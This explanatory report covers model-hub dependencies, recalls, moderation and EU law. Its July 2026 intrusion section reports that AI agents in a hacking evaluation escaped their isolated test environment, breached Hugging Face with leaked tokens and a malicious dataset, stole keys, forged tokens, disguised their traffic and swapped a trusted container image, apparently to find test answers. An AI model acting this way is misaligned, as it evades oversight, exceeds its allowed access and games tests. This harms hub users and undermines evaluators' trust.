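The deletion even affected some people who had their own copy of a derived model. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, can load a model from a single file, but for this family it read the settings that describe how the parts fit together from Runway's repository. The next day, dn6, a Diffusers developer, explained that loading still worked for anyone who had that repository in their cache. Others could take the settings from DreamShaper, another model on the hub, until the developers fixed the library.

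People learned about the deletion haphazardly. muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* on the page of a model that depended on Runway's, telling other users to switch to something else. Almost a year later, aki0327 mistook the error for a licence problem and asked for access in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*.

The hosting company DeepInfra instead sends requests for the old name to a newer model, SDXL Turbo, having replaced the original because of low usage, according to its page *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*. Customers' programs keep running but get pictures from a different model, and someone who never visits the page may not find out why the style has changed.

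By early September 2024, a community account called stable-diffusion-v1-5 had uploaded a copy of the original, and a later Hugging Face listing shows 2.36 million downloads for that copy. Comfy-Org hosts another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and says that one of its files has the same hash as Runway's. A user can confirm this only with a hash recorded before the deletion or an old copy of the file.

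The model's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed them to do this. It gives users irrevocable permission to copy and distribute the model, provided they pass on the licence and its bans on harmful uses, which include exploiting children. Runway could therefore delete its own repository but could not recall the copies. Under the licence, users should also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but this doesn't help when the publisher withdraws a model without replacing it.

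The volunteers did a lot of good and little harm if Runway only wanted to stop maintaining the model, but if Runway was trying to reduce the number of illegal images, they largely undid that effort.

### How many models disappear

Horwitz and colleagues found that publishers had deleted 1,612 (4.8%) of 33,870 models from which others descend. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that only 95 (0.2%) of 52,227 language-model repositories became inaccessible during the study, some perhaps because their owners had renamed them. Neither figure is an annual rate, and the two are hard to compare because the first covers every deletion up to the time of the study, while the second covers only repositories that became inaccessible while the study was under way.

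Even the lower figure, 0.2%, would mean more than 5,000 lost models among the 2,669,500 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted in February 2026. Most of the lost models probably have few users.

After Runway's models disappeared, Stability AI's well-known Stable Diffusion 2 family also became unavailable, for unclear reasons. In the forum thread *Repository Not Found for url*, students on an online AI course report that an exercise failed because it tried to download one of these models. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* says that Microsoft withdrew those models in July 2026, but the site is anonymous and its report is unconfirmed.

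A model can go missing from a hub without having been withdrawn. The discussion *Message "Sorry, we can't find the page you are looking for* shows that in May 2023, a bug at Hugging Face temporarily hid models published by some popular organisations. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also got a "not found" error at the time, and they couldn't tell from it whether to wait or look for a replacement.

### Advisories and yanking in ordinary software

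Software developers have better tools for both problems. When somebody finds a flaw in a package, a public advisory lists the affected versions, for example "all versions before 2.3.1". Programs such as pip-audit compare these ranges with the versions a developer has installed and recommend an update.

PyPI also lets publishers of Python packages "yank" a release. The installer then ignores that release unless a developer has requested its exact version, so existing products that have pinned it can still install it.

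| Tool | Software packages | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A public record that other programs can read | A scan result on the file's page, or a warning that the publisher writes on the model card |
| Version range | Covers every affected release in one line | Hard to write, because commit hashes have no numerical order and few models have version numbers |
| Update | The developer installs the corrected package | Works for the model itself, but not for models derived from it |
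| Yanking | Hides a release but still delivers it to those who pinned it | No documented equivalent |

Among the other hubs, OpenGradient numbers its releases, which would make version ranges possible, but it has no documented way to warn people who use an old release. Google scans Vertex AI for models with missing authors and blocks them rather than yanking them. Deprecation under the draft standard ERC-7992 affects only programs that check the registry.

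Hugging Face could add yanking fairly easily by refusing requests that give only a model's name while still delivering exact revisions. At present this would help few people, because most projects don't specify a revision and would break just as they do when a model is deleted. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 12% of projects specify one, and reports much the same in its own data.

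Banyongrakkul and colleagues also compared 4,988 releases of 323 projects on GitHub. The projects changed which models they used in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed software libraries. Only 86 of the 539 models studied had any sign of a version in their names. If projects act on a warning about a model only during their normal updates, the warning could take a long time to have any effect.

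### Why a derived model is hard to patch

A developer can replace a library without changing the rest of a program because the library is kept separate from the program's own code. Fine-tuning mixes the parent's weights with what the new model has learned, so the parent's weights cannot be replaced separately. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the parent and 0.62 after fine-tuning. If the parent's publisher later corrects it to 0.45, the derived model still has 0.62.

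Its developer could apply the same correction, −0.05, and get 0.57. But the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so this might leave the fault in place or damage what the model learned in fine-tuning. The developer would have to test the result from scratch. Repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected parent is more reliable, but it requires the original training data, money for computing, and a developer who still cares about the model. If the model was merged from several parents, it may be unclear which one caused the fault.

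Some repairs are much simpler. If the fault is malicious code in a pickle file, a developer can extract the weights in an isolated environment and save them as safetensors. If the derived model is only a compressed copy, anyone can make a new one from the corrected parent.

### What a recall would need

Recalling a faulty model requires a record of which models and products contain it. Software companies keep such records as a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) describes a machine-readable AI version that also covers models, training data and their origins. The study scores each model's record out of 100 for completeness, but a complete record may still be false.

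A bill of materials for the clinic's version of toothfAIry would list the exact revision of DentalAI's model, the data used to fine-tune it and the software that loads the fine-tuned model. The clinic can't publish its patients' X-rays. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends linking a record to such data cryptographically instead of including it. The clinic could publish a hash of the X-rays, so that an auditor with access to them could later confirm which ones it had used.

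The groups that maintain SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for software bills of materials, are also working on AI versions. Stalnaker argues that model cards leave out too much to supply the contents. Hugging Face could fill in part of the record itself. When a training program downloads a parent model from the hub and uploads a new one, the library could add the parent's commit hash automatically and let the publisher correct it.

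The notice also needs a standard format. Nguyen and colleagues suggest records similar to VEX, a format in which software makers state whether a known flaw affects their product. A notice for a model could contain:

- the hashes of the faulty files
- a description of the fault, including whether it is in the weights or elsewhere in the files
- each derived model's status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation
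- a replacement or another remedy
- the name and signature of whoever issued the notice.

Most derived models would start as "under investigation", because nobody can tell from ancestry alone whether fine-tuning has removed a fault. Their publishers would update the status after testing them.

Reaching the people who use the model is harder. Hugging Face can contact the publishers of derived models and Spaces through their accounts, but many people download models anonymously. Gated models are an exception, since users have to log in and usually give an e-mail address. Nguyen and colleagues propose showing a warning when a program requests a flagged model through the hub's download library. This would reach many products at once, but not those that run from a cached copy or a container image. Hugging Face should therefore also publish all notices in a feed. Companies could compare it with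 their own bills of materials without telling anyone which models they use.

Someone must also have the authority to issue a notice. The publisher usually knows the model best, but it may have lost interest or planted the fault itself. It may also be unclear who has the right to withdraw the model. Stability AI once asked Hugging Face to remove Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, the hub marked the repository as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

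The hub should be able to issue a warning about a safety fault without the publisher's consent. It should first give the publisher a few days to respond, unless the model is already causing harm. Outside researchers should be able to propose warnings and appeal if the hub refuses. The publisher of a parent model should be able to send notices to the publishers of derived models but not disable their work, since it could use that power against competitors. Because stopping delivery is a much bigger step than a warning, for most faults the hub should first give existing users time to pin the old revision or move to another model.

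## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

If an intruder breaks into a model hub, only the hub has the records to find out what happened to the files it stores. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, when an intruder had access to part of its production systems from 11 to 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. Both companies believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

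### From the attack to the August reports

OpenAI ran the test with some of the models' safeguards switched off, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents found a way around this restriction. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July they found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Programs use these tokens in place of passwords, and all 14 belonged to accounts that could upload files. The next day, the agents uploaded a dataset that exploited faults in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. This gave them initial access to Hugging Face's systems, where they found credentials that they used to reach other systems.

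Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI program that sorts security alerts discovered the attack. The company published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline shows that several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems did not connect them or give them enough priority.

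Hugging Face then had to analyze about 17,600 actions. It first tried commercial language models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the traffic.

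OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

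On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report goes back further, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

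### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to at least one cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys.

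The agents reached much less customer data. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that appeared connected to the hacking test, along with records of searches. The agents also read an internal database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had written to it or copied it in bulk.

### Whether they altered anything

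Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. None of the later reports describes a change to a hosted model.

It is less clear whether the agents altered users' public datasets. They used public datasets on the hub to pass commands and stolen data to one another, and OpenAI says they "repurposed" one public dataset repository to hold private data. OpenAI does not identify the repository's owner or say whether the agents changed any existing files. If the repository belonged to someone whose token had leaked, the agents did alter a user's public dataset, but they could have done so through that user's account without breaking into Hugging Face.

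The agents also had write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. noze says a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion. The change never became part of a release. Dubach writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped, which is consistent with both accounts.

Hugging Face compared its published container images and packages with their expected hashes, and they matched. In its disclosure, it doesn't explain how it checked the models, and neither noze nor Dubach mentions a hash comparison for them. Hugging Face may have made one, or it may have reviewed the agents' actions and found none that altered a model. Such a review would be a weaker check, because it covers only the actions that investigators could recover.

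The conclusion is still probably right, since altering a stranger's model would not have helped the agents find test answers. But they did tamper with trusted files when doing so could help. Inside OpenAI's network, they replaced a trusted container image with their own version so that a test machine would run it, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. An intruder who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could try the same substitution with a popular model.

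### Advice to users and repairs

Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It didn't suggest that they compare their models with earlier copies, and the disclosure contains no hashes for such a comparison. The company promised to contact affected customers and partners directly. Neither noze nor Dubach mentions whether it contacted the owners of the five datasets.

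Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. Serious alerts now reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which they did not do on the weekend of the intrusion. These repairs should make another break-in harder, but they don't give people who rely on the hub any new way to check a model.

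### What a dependant could find out alone

Suppose the shop that sorts product photographs with custom-resnet50d had recorded the hashes of its files in June. On 16 July, it could have downloaded its pinned revision again, hashed the files and confirmed within minutes that they were unchanged, without relying on Hugging Face's statements. A hash first recorded on 12 July would be much weaker evidence, because an intruder might already have changed the file. The June hashes also couldn't show whether a new revision from that weekend was genuine.

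If the publisher signs its models, anyone who depends on them could check the signature and then accept the new revision. Someone with one of the 14 leaked tokens could upload files in the publisher's name but could not sign them without the publisher's signing key or login. However, according to noze, the agents stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and then made valid tokens. On a hub that vouches for its publishers' signatures, as in Kaggle's prototype, a similar theft might let an intruder sign as any publisher.

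A dependant that fetched the model by name on 12 July has few ways to check whether the file was altered. If its cache survived, it can see which commit it received and look for unexpected commits in the repository's history. But that history comes from the same hub as the file, so it is not independent evidence. A cloud machine that has since shut down may have left no copy. The dependant could ask someone who had pinned the model for their hashes, or find an older copy on another hub. Otherwise it has to rely on Hugging Face's statement.

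Hashes and signatures do not help detect data theft. A customer might notice in its account activity that someone else had used its token, but it would depend on Hugging Face to disclose that an intruder had read its private dataset from inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Weaknesses in hosted applications

Users also leak tokens through the applications they run on model hubs. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public applications, of which 938,602 were on Hugging Face, 8,604 on ModelScope and 25,340 on Replicate, which charges users to run other people's models. They found ten ways to attack the applications or their users. They used a program to search the code and container images for signs of security problems, and checked samples of two kinds of result by hand.

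| Weakness | Flagged by the program | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A user's input could run as a command | 1,442 places in the code | 83 of 300 |
| The application writes passwords or other secrets to its log | 936 applications | 94 of 500 |
| An outdated version of Gradio, a toolkit for web interfaces, with known flaws | 139,475 applications | No sample |
| Tokens or keys left in the code or container image | 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications | No sample |

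The first two counts are several times too high. If the samples are typical, about 400 of the 1,442 places and 176 of the 936 applications have a real fault. The Gradio figure is based only on versions, so some of those applications may not be exploitable. The program also missed some faults. Among 100 high-risk applications it had not flagged, the researchers found three where input could run as a command and two that leaked secrets.

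The leaked tokens included 125 instances of Hugging Face keys. One key belonged to Replicate's team, which had left it in the container image of an official application. The same key then appeared in the images of 76 other applications.

Some weaknesses came from the hubs' design. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an application's developer, but any user could request a public application's log by another route. Developers who stored passwords in the hub's protected settings, as it advised, could still expose them if the application printed them. 9,372 applications logged what their users typed, and 62 of these logged medical information.

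Hugging Face also creates an application's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen. The names user/space-name and user-space/name therefore lead to the same address. If the owner of the first application deletes it, a stranger can create the second and take over the address. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites with embedded Hugging Face applications, and nine of them still pointed to an address that an attacker could claim this way.

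Attackers were already misusing the hubs. The study found 27 applications with apparent backdoors, some more than a year old, and 43 that contained cryptocurrency miners. One user had copied an application together with its backdoor.

Hugging Face fixed several of the reported problems and paid the researchers $2,369. Only eight of the 27 backdoored applications disappeared after the researchers reported them. The open logs were still unfixed when they wrote the paper, so they left that flaw out of the 643 warning emails they sent to developers. This kept knowledge of the flaw from spreading further, but it also meant developers didn't learn from the emails that strangers could read their logs. The study mentions no specific fix by Replicate or ModelScope.

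### Notice to dependants

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after it cut off the agents. It added details on 27 July and corrected some of them on 30 July, for instance by softening a claim that the five datasets contained test answers. An early notice with dated corrections is much more useful to people who rely on the hub than a complete account a month later, because they can replace tokens and stop updates in the meantime.

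Many people who depend on the hub's models may never have seen Hugging Face's post about the intrusion. One reader commented under the post to ask for a feed that would announce future incidents, and got no reply there. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer security agency, passed the news on five days later in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). After an earlier breach, in which someone gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, Hugging Face e-mailed the affected users, according to Dataconomy (2024). E-mail doesn't reach anonymous users, so a public feed of notices about faulty models should cover breaches too. Each breach notice should give the dates of the intrusion and the hashes of all files that changed during it.

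OpenAI reported that its agents had already used leaked Hugging Face tokens in May, although it has found no connection with the July attack. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face at the time, the hub could have cancelled those tokens and searched for more. Any company whose systems come across a working token for a hub should report it to the hub, even if nobody has misused it yet.

### Outside audit

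Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but Dubach found no published results from them as of 16 August. According to OpenAI (2026), the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behavior. Hugging Face and OpenAI independently found the same stolen credentials, so their records support each other. Still, noze noted after the July timeline that nobody had independently confirmed Hugging Face's forensic findings. A study of the agents' behavior also cannot establish that millions of stored models are intact.

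An auditor could not rule out tampering by checking a small sample. If an intruder had altered one model out of 3 million, a random check of 30,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need to compare every file, or at least every popular one, with a hash recorded before the attack. The hub could make this practical by regularly sending the hashes of all new revisions to a public log kept by another organisation. Users who fetch models by name could also check their downloads against the log.

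### Should a hub count as critical infrastructure?

The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires companies in certain important sectors, including cloud computing, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The directive does not mention model hubs, but a hub that runs models and applications for customers might qualify as a cloud computing provider.

There is a good case for including the largest hubs. An intruder who altered a popular model on Hugging Face could affect many companies' products the next time those products started. The July attack came close enough to make this a realistic concern, because the agents had administrator-level access and permission to change source code.

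On the other hand, customers can keep their own copy of a model, which they can't do with electricity. Most hosted models also have few users. The cost of audits and reporting could drive small hubs out of business and leave everyone more dependent on the largest one. OpenMMLab, with its 16 repositories, shouldn't need the same compliance staff as Hugging Face. A hub's duties should therefore depend on how many products fetch files from it. Above some threshold, a hub should have to report breaches by a fixed deadline, accept regular outside audits and keep its hashes in a log it does not control.

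## Removing harmful models from Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai

Hub operators also have to decide what to do with models that work as their publishers intended but that others find harmful. Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and Michael Veale of University College London compared how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai deal with such models. Civitai specialises in image models and also runs them for its users.

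### Some early removals

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained this language model on years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism, then let it post there thousands of times without telling the other users. AI researchers objected, some of them on the model's own page. Hugging Face first required users to request access and then disabled downloads. It left the page up, so researchers could still read about the model but not test it.

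DeepNude was a program that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. In 2019, its developer withdrew it within days of the first press report, but other people put copies on GitHub. GitHub removed them under its ban on sexually obscene material.

Gorwa and Veale also discuss two models that imitated the singing voice of Chinese president Xi Jinping. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, Hugging Face took both down. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site. The difference in treatment looks political, but it would also arise if people had complained only about the Xi models, since a hub that acts mainly on complaints will often treat similar models differently.

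Civitai also helped people commission such models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer a reward for a model of a particular person, in a virtual currency they could buy with real money. Most of the bounties for real people were for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

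### Why the file is hard to judge

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they can contain content and are also open-ended tools. Some image models can reproduce pictures from their training data almost exactly, so a photographer might reasonably say that the file contains her photo. The same file can also produce any number of new pictures.

Moderators can often tell whether a photo breaks the rules by looking at it, but to judge a model they have to run it, and its output depends on the prompt and settings. Adapters are even harder to judge because users can combine them. One adapter may reproduce an actress's face, and another may add a pornographic style. Each has lawful uses, and a moderator who checked them separately would find nothing illegal in either file, but a user who loads both can make fake pornography of the actress.

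Moderators therefore rely heavily on the model's page. Its name, tags or explicit sample pictures can reveal what the model is for. But an uploader who expects moderators to object can leave these out and share the link elsewhere.

Testing can also be illegal. The obvious way for a moderator to check whether a model produces sexual images of children is to generate one, which is a crime in many countries unless the law makes an exception for such tests.

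### Licences, gates and automatic checks

Gorwa and Veale describe several practices that hubs and publishers have developed in response, and consider all of them important but limited.

A licence that bans harmful uses, like Stable Diffusion 1.5's, gives the publisher a legal claim against people who break its terms, but the publisher rarely knows who they are. Licences are more useful to the hub, which can cite a breach as a reason to remove a derived model.

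A publisher on Hugging Face can gate a model and add questions to the access request, such as the user's employer or the purpose of their research. The publisher approves requests automatically or one at a time. A program that downloads the model needs an access token from an approved user, so gating an existing model will break products that download it anonymously.

Gating works well when the publisher is careful and the model has a small, identifiable group of legitimate users, such as researchers who study hate speech. It does little when the publisher wants the model to spread, since they won't turn it on. It also can't stop an approved user from uploading a copy elsewhere.

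Automatic checks can find harmful models before anybody complains. A hub can search model names and descriptions for celebrities' names, run an image classifier on the sample pictures, or compare each new file's hash with those of models it has removed. Comparing hashes takes little compute but misses altered copies.

Gorwa and Veale also discuss open policy development. GitHub, for instance, publishes draft rules for public comment. This can help a site notice that a proposed ban would affect legitimate projects, though commenters are more likely to be developers than the women in the deepfakes.

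### Current rules and appeals

ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* says that Hugging Face prohibits sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent, and the disclosure of private information. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* says that uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse, and that users can file complaints about moderation decisions.

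Hugging Face sets a clear timetable only for copyright removals. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, an uploader can contest a copyright removal, and the claimant then has 14 US business days to go to court before Hugging Face may restore the file. ConductAtlas found that the clause covering other removals is open-ended and sets no notice requirement or deadline for appeals. It warns that businesses could suddenly lose a model they rely on, and advises companies to keep local copies of critical models hosted there.

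Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, while a report on a comment goes to the moderators. Public reports let the publisher respond and other users see the dispute. But a woman who reports a model that makes fake nudes of her would have to draw attention to it, unless she knows she can e-mail the company instead. Reports about sexual images of real people should be private by default.

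Since 2024, GitHub has banned projects that promote the use of synthetic media for non-consensual intimate images. It lets users appeal and publishes the copyright takedown notices it acts on. If a notice concerns only part of a repository, GitHub usually gives the owner a chance to remove that part before it acts. It also leaves forks (other users' copies) online unless the notice covers them. This protects people who have built on a project, but it also means a harmful project can survive in its forks.

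GitHub's transparency reports count removed repositories without separating models from other code, so they don't show how many models it removes. Much of the public evidence about Hugging Face's removals comes from journalists who reported models and then checked whether the site had removed them.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai changed its rules mainly because it needed to accept credit cards. It had long allowed models of real people. Stripe, which once processed Civitai's payments, had a policy against serving adult businesses, and 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* criticised Stripe for working with Civitai anyway.

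Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that it also stopped people from earning money with content that depicted real people and made such content harder to find. Its card processor still dropped it. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*, Civitai suspended card payments from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy its virtual currency or start a new membership.

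The day before, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the removal a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and says it had to be finished that week. The ban covers public figures and private individuals, and applies even to pictures suitable for children. On this wording, an actress could not share a model she had made of herself. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* notes that Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe.

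404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under the same kind of pressure. Tensor.Art described the restriction as temporary.

Payment companies achieved within days what years of criticism had not. They went well beyond what the law required, and uploaders who lost harmless models could not appeal to them. A payment company has little reason to distinguish models that make fake nudes from harmless ones, because it earns almost nothing from either and both might embarrass it.

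Many of the models moved to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them there. The company told the news site Transformer that people who knew of such content should report it on Hugging Face or by e-mail. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, its reporter sent the company the addresses of all the models mentioned in the article, and Hugging Face removed only some of them.

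A moderator who spent 15 minutes on each of 5,000 models would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. If Civitai shared the hashes of the files it had removed, Hugging Face could find exact copies automatically and leave its staff to examine the rest. Hugging Face would still have to decide for itself what to do with each group of models, because Civitai's list would include some harmless ones.

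### EU law: the hub as a host

Suppose a hobbyist in Spain trains an adapter on 20 photos of a television presenter and uploads it to Hugging Face. Combined with a popular image model, the adapter produces convincing pictures of her, clothed or naked. She finds out and wants the adapter removed.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores files at its users' request is a host. A host isn't liable for an illegal file if it doesn't know about the file, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. The EU cannot require a host to monitor everything its users upload. A host doesn't lose this protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal files.

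The presenter can send the hub a notice with the adapter's address and an explanation of why the adapter is illegal. The hub then counts as knowing about the illegality if a careful host could recognise it without a detailed legal examination. It is easy to recognise if the page has explicit sample pictures of her. If the page has only a neutral name and a download button, a lawyer might need to consider data protection, her right to her own image and Spanish criminal law, and the hub could plausibly say that it did not know.

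If the hub removes the adapter, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons, including which law or rule the adapter broke, whether software made the decision, and how to contest it. If the hub makes users' files available to the public, the uploader and the presenter can complain to it free of charge for at least six months. They can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from the complaint procedure.

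These rights protect the person who uploaded a file and the person who reported it. The Act doesn't require the hub to inform people whose products fetch the adapter. When a hub removes a popular model, thousands of people whose products depend on it may lose more than its publisher does, but they receive no statement of reasons and have no clear right to complain.

If the hub runs the adapter itself, the protection for hosts may not cover the pictures that users generate on its machines, because the hobbyist did not store those pictures there. Civitai sells image generation on its own site, so it is more exposed to liability than a hub that only delivers files.

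The Commission directly supervises only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face, with 18 million users worldwide, is probably below that threshold, although its user figure may leave out visitors without an account, whom the law also counts.

### EU law: who is the provider of the model?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on providers, who develop a model or system, or have it developed, and offer it under their own name. This includes providers outside the EU if they put their models on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Uploading a model to a public hub can count as putting it on the market, in which case the provider is the uploader, not the hub.

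The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The image model that the adapter modifies might well qualify.

Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the calculations used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³. A hobbyist who trains an adapter for an hour on a graphics card that does 10¹⁴ calculations a second uses 3.6 × 10¹⁷, or about a millionth of the threshold. Nearly everyone who publishes an adapter or a lightly fine-tuned model will be far below it.

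Providers of general-purpose models have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to developers who build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source publishers are exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

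The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict access to it or withdraw it. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

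These powers do little to help the presenter. The Commission could act against the company behind the image model, for example for failing to publish a summary of its training data, but this would not remove the adapter. Even if the company withdrew its model, other people would still have copies.

### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. The amended Act prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

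The Commission had not proposed either ban. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces both to a scandal in late 2025 over fake nudes produced by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), complains that lawmakers rushed the bans through and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

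A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system meant to produce the prohibited material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider also breaks the ban if its system's design makes such results foreseeable and reproducible and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Examples of these measures in the law's introductory recitals include removing harmful training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

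According to the recitals, the ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons or nude pictures of people who don't exist. It also doesn't cover changing the background of an existing nude photo, because that reveals no more of the person's body.

Under the European Parliament and the Council's text, what a provider must do when users get round a model's safeguards depends partly on how it released the model, and the text gives open-source releases as an example. Providers must anticipate workarounds that need no significant technical modification. This suggests that the image model's publisher would be responsible if a simple change of wording defeated its filter, but probably not if somebody retrained the model. A company that runs a model on its own website can do more, because it can watch for misuse and correct it.

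It is unclear whether the ban covers the hobbyist's adapter. The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is even less complete than a model. The Act also defines making a system available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is given away, so a hobbyist with no business might fall outside the definition. Someone who uses a system privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act, so that person's conduct is left to criminal law.

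A Hugging Face page where visitors can use the adapter directly would look much more like a system. Civitai's image generator clearly is one, so the company will need adequate safeguards for it in the EU.

| Who | Likely position under the new bans |
|---|---|
| Hub that only stores the adapter | Not a provider, but has to respond to notices as a host |
| Hub that generates pictures on its own site | Provider, and needs adequate safeguards |
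| Hobbyist who uploads the adapter | Uncertain, because an adapter may not be a system and the upload may not be commercial |
| Company whose app undresses people in photos | Provider of a prohibited system |
| Publisher of the original image model | Responsible if it offers a system without adequate safeguards |
| Person who makes fake nudes at home | Outside the AI Act, but possibly guilty of a crime |

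Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans. New guidelines should state whether an adapter published for undressing people in photos counts as a system. If adapters don't count, the law will apply to the websites that offer this but not to many of the files that make them possible.

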